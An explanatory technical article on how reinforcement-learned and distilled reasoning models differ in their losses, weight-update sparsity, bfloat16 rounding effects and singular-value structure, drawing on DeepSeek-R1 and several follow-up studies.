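# Weight and activation differences between reinforcement-learned and distilled models

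## Training by reward and training by imitation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers have two main ways to make one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts questions itself, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text it wrote in attempts that earned a reward, usually for a correct final answer. In distillation, the model learns to reproduce reasoning written by another model, called the teacher. The two kinds of model can produce very similar text, full of checks, second thoughts and the word "wait", but they may still differ internally. Whether they do bears on the AI safety question of whether training by reward is more likely than training by imitation to leave a model with something that deserves to be called a goal.

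### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are the stored numbers that determine this computation. There are often billions of them, arranged mostly in large matrices. Training changes the weights, but after training they stay the same regardless of the input. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular text. They exist only while the model runs and differ between texts.

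Most comparisons of activations use the residual stream. For each token, the model passes one vector, typically a few thousand numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Because every layer adds to the same vector, a researcher can give the same text to two models trained from the same starting model and measure the distance between their vectors at a given layer and token. The result always depends on the text the researcher chose, whereas a comparison of weights doesn't require any text.

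### One maths problem, two routes

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained models by both reward and imitation and describes the two methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In one problem from its training data, a₁ to aₙ are positive numbers that add up to 17, and S(n) is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which S(n) is a whole number, and the answer is 12.

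Distillation begins with a teacher model, here a checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1 from partway through its training, after a first round of RL. DeepSeek had it answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers with readable working. In the surviving trace (the written working) for this problem, the teacher treats each term as the long side of a right-angled triangle, derives S(n) = √(n⁴ + 289), stops to write "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", and then factors 289 to reach 12. The student model receives the question and the first stretch of this trace and computes probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make the teacher's next token more probable, and this repeats for each token to the end of the trace. The maths samples in DeepSeek's set average about 6,100 tokens, so a single problem supplies thousands of small corrections.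 The student never attempts the problem during this training, and nobody checks whether it could solve it.

In RL, the model learns from answers it generates itself instead of copying a trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL alone, generated 16 answers to each question, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. If four of the 16 are correct, training makes every token in those four more probable and every token in the other twelve less probable. This includes wrong steps in a correct answer and sound steps in an incorrect one, because the program checks only the final answer. (DeepSeek also gave an equally weighted reward for putting the working between the proper tags.) The model then generates answers to other questions with slightly different weights.

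### The two losses

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses next to each other:

SFT loss = −E[ log p(y|x) ], with y taken from given texts

RL loss = −E[ A(x,y) · log p(y|x) ], with y sampled from the model itself

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given texts, and distillation is SFT on a teacher's traces. In both lines, x is the question, y is a whole answer, p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that answer, and E is an average over questions and answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a model can learn to copy an answer one token at a time. A is the advantage, which is positive when an answer did better than the model's other answers to the same question and negative when it did worse.

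The formulas differ in the source of y and in the factor A. In SFT, y comes from a fixed collection, while in RL the model generates it. The factor A weights each answer by its reward, and when A is negative, training lowers that answer's probability. SFT weights every text equally. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) makes much the same division by writing SFT, RL and several methods in between as one gradient formula, in which the data source and a coefficient vary by method. For SFT, the coefficient is 1.

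Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in the same work, is a common way of computing A. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO drops that network. To get A, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With four correct answers out of 16 and rewards of 1 and 0, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is correct, it gets about +3.9, so a rare success has much more weight than a routine one. If all 16 succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model, by ignoring further gains once a token's probability has moved outside a set range.

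Many GRPO runs add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each possible output, weighted by the first set. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Otherwise, the result can depend on which model's probabilities come first. If the starting model gives two possible next tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 when weighted by the starting model's probabilities and 0.37 when weighted by the trained model's.

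The penalty discourages drift away from a reference model, usually the one RL started from, so a finding that an RL model stayed close to its starting point means less if training included the penalty. The RL run in *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty could not keep the model close to its starting point over the run's 10,400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues also omitted it in their comparisons.

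### On-policy and off-policy data

In RL, the model that makes the choices is called the policy. On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, at or near its current state. Off-policy data comes from a teacher, a human writer, or a much earlier version of the same model. The definition of on-policy data includes "near" because developers sample in bulk. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so the model had changed 15 times by the time it reached the last batch.

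The source of the text and the weighting by reward usually change together when a developer switches from SFT to RL, but nothing forces them to. Shenfeld and colleagues separated them with four training methods:

| | Only raises good answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Text fixed beforehand | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, which are regenerated as training goes on. SimPO trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, both from outside the model. In experiments comparing these methods, whether the answers came from the model itself mattered more than whether training included incorrect answers, so the label "RL against SFT" is somewhat imprecise. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher scores each token.

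### Why reward might build a goal, and why imitation might copy one

RL and distilled models might be expected to differ because their losses reward different things. Under RL, the responses that training strengthens may have little in common across thousands of questions except that they reached the correct result. A mechanism that represents the correct result and selects steps towards it would help on all of them, which gives some reason to expect RL to produce one. A distilled student is rewarded for matching the next token, whether or not the step helps reach a result. It might do this by learning patterns that only resemble goal pursuit, such as a suspiciously short derivation tending to precede "wait", and "wait" tending to precede a check. On this view, the RL model should contain a change that the distilled model lacks, one that represents an outcome and causally steers choices towards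 it across different situations.

The style of a model's output cannot settle whether the model was trained by reward or by imitation, because reward alone can produce the reflective style that distillation copies. DeepSeek counted reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's output and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over training, with "wait" almost absent early on and common after step 8,000. R1-Zero had been given no traces to copy at any stage of fine-tuning. Distinguishing the two kinds of training therefore requires looking at the weights and activations.

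Imitation may also pass on the teacher's goal of reaching a correct answer. DeepSeek's students imitated traces from a model already trained with RL, and DeepSeek had filtered those traces for correct answers. To predict such traces well on unfamiliar problems, a student may need to track what the teacher tracked, including whether the working so far is heading for a correct result. Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that a model learns this goal either, since the reward strengthens a lucky guess as readily as a sound derivation.

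Whatever does the pursuing may also have been there before either kind of training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the starting model's reasoning capacity bounds what RL can achieve, while distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher. If so, more would be new in the distilled model, the reverse of what the argument from reward suggests. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its raw pretrained model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with much mathematical reasoning. As a check, it ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before the first public reasoning model, and still reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME (a competition for strong high-school students), against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This result makes it less likely that RL merely revived copied reasoning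 traces, but it doesn't show what RL built instead.

### Which models researchers can compare

The easiest models to study are public ones. DeepSeek released six distilled models under the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained by SFT alone on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning traces. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as did an RL model called Oat-Zero, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compares all three. Researchers can also survey many public models at once, as *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) does with more than 20, but they then know less about how the individual models differ from each other.

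Models trained by RL and by distillation from the same starting point still differ in many ways besides the training method. DeepSeek trained one Qwen2.5-32B model by RL and another by distillation. The distillation run started with a learning rate (the size of each step in the weights) of 6 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times that of the RL run. It made two to three passes through the data, or roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates, while the RL run took a little over 10,000 steps. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME and the RL model 47.0%. Any difference between the weights of two such models therefore reflects the step size, the questions and the difference in ability as well as the training method. This affects how to interpret the finding that RL leaves many stored weights exactly as they were.

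Controlled pairs remove some of the confounding in comparisons of ready-made checkpoints. For this reason, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained an SFT model and an RL model from the same start on the same dataset, once from Qwen3-4B-Base and once from Qwen2.5-7B. The training text still differed, because the SFT models imitated full traces from a teacher while the RL models learned from their own answers. The trained models also differed in ability. From Qwen3-4B-Base, the RL model scored 77.0% on a set of 500 maths problems and the SFT model 68.4%. Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with this imbalance by training dozens of models by each method with different settings, so that they could compare models with the same score on the new task.

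### What "base" refers to

In most of this literature, "base model" means the model a training run started from, which is often not a raw pretrained model. Shenfeld and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The largest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model started from an instruction-tuned Llama. In the chain of public OLMo-2-1B checkpoints that *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists, the RL stages come after SFT and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Exceptions such as R1-Zero and the RL-Zero 7B model in *Olmo 3* (2025) are valuable because they were trained by RL directly from a raw pretrained model.

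RL that starts from a distilled model needs the most careful interpretation. DeepSeek ran RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, to test a reward for keeping to one language. The final model in such a run may be very close to the starting model, but the starting model was already trained on hundreds of thousands of a teacher's traces and still contains the changes from that distillation. Subtracting the starting model from the final one isolates what RL changed. It doesn't measure how far the final model is from the original pretrained model, and a goal the student had already picked up from its teacher would not show up in the difference unless RL had altered it.

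DeepSeek-R1 itself was trained with both methods, first SFT on a few thousand traces, then RL, then SFT on the 800,000 samples, then RL again. Sources disagree about where the second round of SFT started. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that it continued from the checkpoint produced by the first round of RL, whereas DeepSeek's own appendix reports that it started from the raw pretrained model. On DeepSeek's account, the final model contains none of the weight changes from the first round of RL, and only the text that checkpoint generated carried over.

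## How many weights change

The simplest way to compare a trained model with its base model is to count how many stored weights are the same in both. Researchers call the share of unchanged weights the update sparsity. If m of a model's n weights differ after training, the update sparsity is 1 − m/n. "Sparse" refers only to the change, so a model can have a very sparse update even if almost none of its weights are zero.

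### Counts from public checkpoints

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten pairs of public checkpoints from before and after a training stage they classed as RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86.0%. Three SFT stages, two starting from Llama 3.1 models and one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. All three SFT stages predate DeepSeek-R1, so their training texts did not include its traces.

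Mukherjee and colleagues count preference methods as RL. Six of the ten pairs come from methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead of having the model attempt questions. The highest figure, 96.0%, comes from KTO, another preference method. The four models that learned from their own answers range from 68.5%, for the RL model in *DeepSeekMath*, to 86.0%, for R1-Zero. A Mistral model in the appendix, trained with a preference method called ORPO, falls below the range for the ten pairs, at 53.2%.

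Weights changed about as little without a KL penalty as with one. When the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of changed weights in nearly every weight matrix. Only the small normalisation layers hardly changed.

### Training only the weights that changed

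If RL changes only a fraction of a model's weights, training only those weights might be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training a model, recording which weights changed, and then retraining from the same starting model with the same data, settings and number of updates. In the second run, they set the gradient (the direction and strength with which the loss pushes each weight) to zero for every weight that had not changed in the first run. They ran the experiment with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, and with PRIME, an on-policy RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

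The restricted models scored at least as well as the fully trained ones. With PRIME, the restricted model solved 72.2% of 500 maths problems and the fully trained one 69.8%, a 12-problem gap that could be due to chance. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% over five reasoning tests and the fully trained one 40.3%. The final weights of the restricted and fully trained models agreed to within 0.00001 on 90.5% of weights for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO, and to within 0.0001 on all weights for both.

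The agreement between the weights is weaker evidence than it sounds. Weights outside the recorded set match automatically, because the restricted run froze them and the full run had barely moved them. If the full PRIME run left about 77% of the weights unchanged, as the public PRIME checkpoint did, only 23% could differ, and about 40% of those did. The looser tolerance of 0.0001 is 200 times the learning rate in these runs. The table of different tolerances stops at 0.00001, so it doesn't show whether the untrained starting model would have passed the same test. The scores matter more, because they indicate that a model can gain the same ability while most of its weights stay exactly the same.

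Training runs that started from the same model changed more of the same weights than chance would predict. Two DPO runs from the same Tulu 3 model, with different random seeds, each changed 36.7% of the weights. The second run changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap was similar even when a DPO run and a PRIME run shared a starting model but differed in data, seed and algorithm. PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

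Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates, which is the number of independent directions each update matrix contains. The updates were sparse but had nearly full rank. In four models, the average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. By contrast, some training methods that use less memory, such as LoRA, restrict each update to a low rank.

The rank of an update is less informative than it looks, because it counts every direction, however small. If a fifth of the entries in a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix change, each row has about 800 changes. Unless those changes follow a strict pattern, the update will have nearly full rank whatever the model learned. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tried, so rank doesn't distinguish RL from SFT either.

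### How rounding keeps a stored weight the same

The checkpoints in these counts store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It uses eight bits for a number's scale and seven for its digits. This gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so larger values are farther apart.

Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/8192, or about 0.00012, apart. A weight of 0.02 is therefore stored as 0.02002, and the next value up is 0.02014. Because the computer rounds to the nearest value, the weight has to move half the spacing, about 0.000061, from 0.02002 before the stored number changes. That takes about 61 steps of 0.000001 in one direction, or about 6 steps of 0.00001.

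A weight of 0.02 is of ordinary size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports median weight sizes between about 0.010 and 0.018 in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

Training software usually preserves these small steps by keeping a second copy of each weight in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing. Researchers call these copies master weights. The software adds every step to the master weight, then rounds the result to bfloat16 for the model's computations. After 61 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, the rounded value changes. Without a master copy, the weight would round back to its starting value after every step.

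The learning rate largely determines the size of a step. Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which changes a weight by

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a gradient stays steady, m and √v are about equal and the step is about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks and so does the step.

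DeepSeek, for example, trained two models from Qwen2.5-32B, one by distillation and one by RL. At the distillation run's starting learning rate of 0.00006, one full-sized step moves a weight near 0.02 almost far enough to change its stored value. The RL run's learning rate was much lower, so it would need about 30 full-sized steps in the same direction to move the weight as far.

### A count that allows for the size of the weight

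Mukherjee and colleagues treated two stored weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed tolerance misses changes to very small weights. Near 0.000001, bfloat16 values are about 0.0000000075 apart, so a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 moves by about 134 of these spacings, but the fixed tolerance counts it as unchanged. The tolerance can miss changes to any weight below about 0.002, because the spacing there is smaller than 0.00001.

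When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in the KTO model, and from 80.8% to 52.5% in a maths model trained with PPO, an older RL method. In the *DeepSeekMath* RL model it barely moved, from 68.5% to 68.1%. Their appendix doesn't give a stricter figure for R1-Zero, so its 86.0% comes from the looser tolerance.

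Zhu and colleagues instead count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so a pair passes only if the stored numbers are identical. Some of their results are:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Five RL runs on maths, code or a mixture | 36.3% to 53.8% |
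| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Two RL runs on maths | 79.7% and 79.9% |
| The 8B model after that SFT | RL on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL on maths | 68.3% |

The corrected figures for RL are mostly lower than the earlier ones, but the gap between RL and SFT remains. The 14B pair is the closest comparison, because the models share a starting point and perform similarly at maths. They come from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*

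The RL runs at 1.5B started from a distilled student that already differed from Qwen-1.5B in 97% of its weights. Among the RL models, the two lowest shares of unchanged weights, 38.4% and 36.3%, belong to the long-running ProRL models, the first of which trained for more than 3,000 steps. This fits the rounding explanation, since a longer run gives more weights time to cross a rounding boundary. But those runs also used a wider mixture of tasks, so length may not be the only reason.

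### Almost every weight moves

If the stored weights stay the same because of rounding, the sparsity should disappear in a higher-precision format. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, the resulting models performed identically, but their updates had no sparsity.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how many weights changed in both the float32 master copy and the bfloat16 copy during the same training. They wanted to reduce network traffic by sending only the changed weights from the computers that train a model to those that generate its answers. They mainly tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which had already been trained to follow instructions, in five RL set-ups, including GRPO and a version in which the model works as an agent. In every set-up, each update changed more than 99.4% of the float32 weights but only 0.60% to 0.70% of the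 bfloat16 weights.

The same update can look more or less sparse depending on the format in which the developer stores the weights. In the GRPO run, 0.61% of the weights changed in bfloat16 and 2.4% changed in FP16, another 16-bit format with finer spacing between values at these sizes. In an 8-bit format, 0.07% changed.

Miahi and Belilovsky examined the gradients in five instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which they trained with GRPO on maths problems without a KL penalty. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same.

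This undermines one of the explanations that Mukherjee and colleagues gave. From checkpoints saved during a PRIME run, they concluded that training never updated about 72% of the weights, that another 8% received updates that cancelled out, and that the remaining 20% formed a consistently active subnetwork. Checkpoints in bfloat16 cannot support the 72% figure, because a master weight can move at every step and still round to the same value in each saved file.

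### Why RL's learning rates leave so few visible changes

Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the pattern to the small learning rates that RL needs. As a rule of thumb, an update has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bfloat16 value in a single step. Their learning rate was 0.000003, so a typical Adam step could change only weights smaller than about 256 × 0.000003, or 0.00077. In the models they examined, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights were larger than that.

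The observed figure of about 99% is higher still. They suggest that many smaller weights also stay the same because their gradients keep changing direction, or because the master weight lies near the middle of its rounding interval. Adam can briefly take steps larger than the learning rate, but with their settings these are never more than ten times as large, and even a step of that size would usually be too small to change a weight of median size.

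If this explanation is right, a higher learning rate should produce more visible changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. But raising it too far can destabilize training, which happened above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO experiments. SFT typically uses higher rates, so its updates cross rounding boundaries more easily.

A comparison of public RL and SFT checkpoints therefore also compares their learning rates. Even the 14B pair, with its similar maths scores, doesn't isolate the training method unless the learning rates matched too. Mukherjee and colleagues instead emphasise the source of the training text, since SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged. Both factors could reduce the number of weights that change, because a low learning rate limits each update and text to which the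 model already assigns high probability needs less correction.

### One update and a whole run

The 99% figures compare a model immediately before and after an update. The figures of 36% to 92%, which cover all the RL runs that Zhu and colleagues counted, compare the starting model with the final one. A weight that needs 61 steps to change its stored value looks unchanged in the first 60 single-step comparisons, but it has changed by the end of the run.

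The share of unchanged weights falls only gradually as the number of updates grows. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the bfloat16 weights were still unchanged after eight updates. Mukherjee and colleagues followed the PRIME run through 21 saved checkpoints. About 7% of the weights differed between consecutive checkpoints, while the share that still matched the starting model levelled off at around 80%.

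Many of the changes must have been to weights that had already changed, and some must have reversed earlier changes. If each interval had changed a new random 7% of the weights, about three quarters of the weights would have changed by the last checkpoint, but only about a fifth had.

Hu and colleagues saw the repetition directly over a much shorter period. By the tenth update, about three quarters of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier update, even though all the earlier updates together had changed less than a tenth of the model. Rounding probably accounts for some of this. When a master weight is near a rounding boundary, a small step across it changes the stored value and a small step back restores it.

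### Whether rounding explains everything

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that it can't be the whole cause. Their training software stores the optimiser state and adds up gradients in float32, so small updates are not simply discarded. If a weight's stored value is the same after thousands of steps, its updates must have been small or must have cancelled out.

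If a weight near 0.02 takes 1,000 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, it moves by 0.001, or about eight bfloat16 spacings. If each step goes up or down at random, the typical distance after 1,000 steps is only about 0.00003, half the distance needed to change the stored value. Rounding therefore hides the random movement but not the persistent movement. This means sparsity over a whole run does contain information about the training, even though sparsity after one step may reflect little beyond the size of the step.

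Their other argument is that the same weights change in different runs. They compared five RL runs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that used different datasets and, in some cases, different algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they report, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the kind of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They argue that rounding alone would not make the same weights change across runs, so RL must have a consistent bias that comes from the starting model.

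Rounding could produce some of this overlap by itself. All five runs began with the same weights, so the same weights were small in every run, and small weights need less movement to change their stored value. The chance baselines in both studies don't allow for this, because they treat every weight in a matrix as equally likely to change. A better baseline would draw random weights of the same sizes as those that changed. Without that baseline, the argument for a further bias depends more on where in each matrix the changes fall than on the overlap.

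### What the count measures

A fresh run starts with each master weight exactly equal to a stored bfloat16 value. The weight counts as changed if it ends more than about half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values from where it started, a distance of 0.2% to 0.4% of its size. Update sparsity over a run is therefore the share of weights whose net movement stayed below that threshold.

By this measure, distillation moved weights farther than RL did. About 97% of the weights in the distilled Qwen-1.5B crossed the threshold, compared with 46% to 64% in the RL runs that started from it. Nearly all the weights receive gradients in RL too, so the difference is in how far they moved overall.

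The unchanged weights in a released bfloat16 model are equal to the base model's, even if rounding is the reason. The parts of the updates that rounding removed remain only in the master copy, so anything the released model can do that its base model could not must come from the changes to its other weights.

If 77% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model stay the same, about 1.6 billion still change, and they are spread across almost every matrix, so anyone looking for a goal in the changed weights still has a large area to search. The float32 runs by Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same performance without any sparsity, so what the model learned did not depend on changing only a few weights.

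The count also doesn't show how far each changed weight moved or how the changes affect the model's behaviour. Measuring the size of the changes helps only a little in predicting their effect. In a small image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the total size of the weight changes explained about a third of the variation in how much of an earlier task networks forgot, whereas the KL divergence between the old and new outputs explained 96%. Some networks whose weights changed a great deal forgot less than others whose weights changed little.

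## Where in the weight matrices the changes fall

A weight matrix amplifies some inputs much more than others, so two changes of the same size can have very different effects depending on where in the matrix they fall. A count of changed weights does not capture this difference. Researchers use singular value decomposition to describe which inputs a matrix amplifies and by how much.

### Singular values and principal directions

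A matrix turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other input is a combination of these two vectors, so their directions and the factors 3 and 1 describe W completely. The factors are called singular values, and the directions are called singular vectors. Singular value decomposition finds them for any matrix. It normally gives one set of directions for inputs and another for outputs, but the two sets are the same for W.

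A matrix in a language model has hundreds or thousands of singular values. The directions with the largest singular values are its principal directions, and the top k of them span its principal subspace. Keeping those k directions and dropping the rest gives the best approximation to the matrix that k directions allow. With k = 1, all four entries of the approximation to W are 1.5.

One measure of how training disturbs this structure is the angle between the old and new principal subspaces. Another is the normalised spectral shift, which compares the singular values σ before and after training:

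shift = ‖σ(new) − σ(old)‖ / ‖σ(old)‖

The two measures detect different changes. Suppose training moves the top-left entry of W from 2 to 2.1 and the bottom-right entry from 2 to 1.9. The principal direction turns by 2.9 degrees, but the singular values move only to about 3.005 and 0.995, a shift of 0.2%. If training instead adds 0.05 to all four entries, the direction does not change and the larger singular value rises to 3.1, a shift of 3.2%. Both changes have a spectral norm of 0.1, so neither can alter the output for an input of length 1 by more than 0.1.

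### The three-part theory

Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of why RL changes some parts of a matrix more than others. It has three parts, which they call the KL anchor, model geometry and precision.

The KL anchor limits how far one RL step can move the model. In an idealised version, the step's target is a distribution proportional to q(y) · exp(R(y)/β), where q(y) is the probability of answer y before the step, R(y) is its reward, and a larger β keeps the target closer to q. The target isn't far from q because it only reweights answers the model already gives. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step, the KL divergence between the new and old models is at most about the divergence between the target and the old model. They argue that GRPO-style clipping has a similar effect in runs without a KL penalty.

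Curvature determines how much a limit on KL divergence restricts the change in weights. Here it means how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in a given direction. If the KL divergence allowed for a matrix's update is at most δ, and the curvature is at least μ in every direction the update uses, the size of the update is at most √(2δ/μ).

Model geometry is the part about location. It begins with a bound on how far the principal subspace can turn:

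sin(angle) ≤ ‖change in W‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

The denominator is the gap between the last singular value inside the subspace and the next one outside it. In the small example, the gap is 2 and the change has norm 0.1, so the angle can't exceed about 2.9 degrees. The first of the two changes almost reaches that limit. The bound requires a gap and is weak where neighbouring singular values are close together, as they often are in large matrices. The underlying theorem uses a gap between old and new singular values, so the simpler formula also requires the change to be small compared with the gap.

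This bound holds for any equally small change, including one from SFT, so it isn't specific to RL. It also doesn't imply that updates avoid principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue for that separately. They reason that a step limited to a fixed KL divergence can be larger where curvature is low, and that principal directions have high curvature, so RL should mostly change the matrix along other directions. The last part of the theory concerns precision, where rounding hides the smallest changes.

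The theory covers a single step, but a run has hundreds or thousands. If each of 1,000 steps rotated a subspace by up to 0.01 degrees, the whole run could rotate it by up to 10 degrees, about as much as SFT does in the measurements below. Zhu and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model rose steadily throughout a run without a KL penalty. Whether RL preserves a matrix's structure over a whole run therefore has to be measured.

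### The same positions in different runs

If the starting model determines where changes fall, different RL runs from the same model should change the same weights. The five RL runs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B changed the same weights more often than expected by chance. Two of them, from the ProRL series, used the same kind of data mixture, but the others used only maths or only code.

The changed positions form stripes, which are horizontal in the query, key and value matrices and vertical in the output matrix. In the query and output matrices, the stripes correspond to particular channels within attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). In a separate run, the stripes were visible by step 240 and remained in the same places at steps 720 and 1,200, while the total number of changes grew. Zhu and colleagues found similar stripes in RL models trained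 from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

This overlap doesn't require a reward. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, compared RL with on-policy distillation, again starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The teacher, DeepScaleR, had been trained with RL from the same model. On-policy distillation changed 52% of the weights that RL had changed, compared with 17% expected by chance. Runs of on-policy distillation with different teachers or questions also overlapped at more than twice the chance rate.

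Rounding could account for some of this overlap, and it could also produce stripes if some channels have smaller weights than others. The shared positions show that the starting model strongly influences where visible changes appear, but not that curvature is the reason.

### Rotation and spectral shift

Zhu and colleagues found much less rotation and spectral shift after RL than after SFT in several models. Most of these comparisons are uneven because RL started from a model that had already been through SFT. The exception is the Qwen3-14B pair, whose models shared a starting point and had similar maths scores. RL also rotated the principal subspaces less than SFT did in this pair.

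Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B. They trained the base model on Dolci-Think, a collection of reasoning traces, then started both RL and on-policy distillation from the resulting model. In a representative layer, SFT turned principal directions by more than 10 degrees, on-policy distillation by about 1 degree and RL by less than 0.5 degrees. The spectral shifts were on the order of 0.001 for SFT, 0.0001 for on-policy distillation and 0.00001 for RL.

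This result replicates the ranking, but the comparison is not fair because SFT had a peak learning rate ten times that of RL and ran for about 5,400 steps, against roughly 1,000 for RL. A larger change can rotate a matrix farther regardless of where in the matrix it falls, so a small rotation may mean only that RL changed the weights less.

Yu and colleagues report both the size of the change and the shift, which allows a rough check. All the runs below started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The SFT models imitated fixed text from the named RL model, while in on-policy distillation the RL model scored text the student generated.

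| Training | Size of change relative to the weights | Spectral shift | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on DeepScaleR's text | 0.83% | 0.00018 | 46 |
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.07% | 0.00002 | 16 |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 9 |
| SFT on JustRL's text | 0.72% | 0.00014 | 28 |
| RL (JustRL) | 0.50% | 0.00204 | 12 |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.12% | 0.00004 | 7 |

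In the DeepScaleR comparison, SFT changed the weights about 11 times as much as RL and shifted the singular values about 9 times as much. The SFT update therefore shifted the singular values no more, relative to its size, than the RL update did. This comparison is rough because the update sizes pool all the weights while the shifts are medians over matrices, but it provides no evidence that RL specifically preserved the singular values.

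JustRL, another RL model, does not fit the pattern. Its spectral shift is 14 times that of SFT on its own text, even though its overall change is smaller. Its changes also fall on principal weights at least as often as SFT's do. RL usually leaves the singular values almost unchanged, but it can change them more than SFT does.

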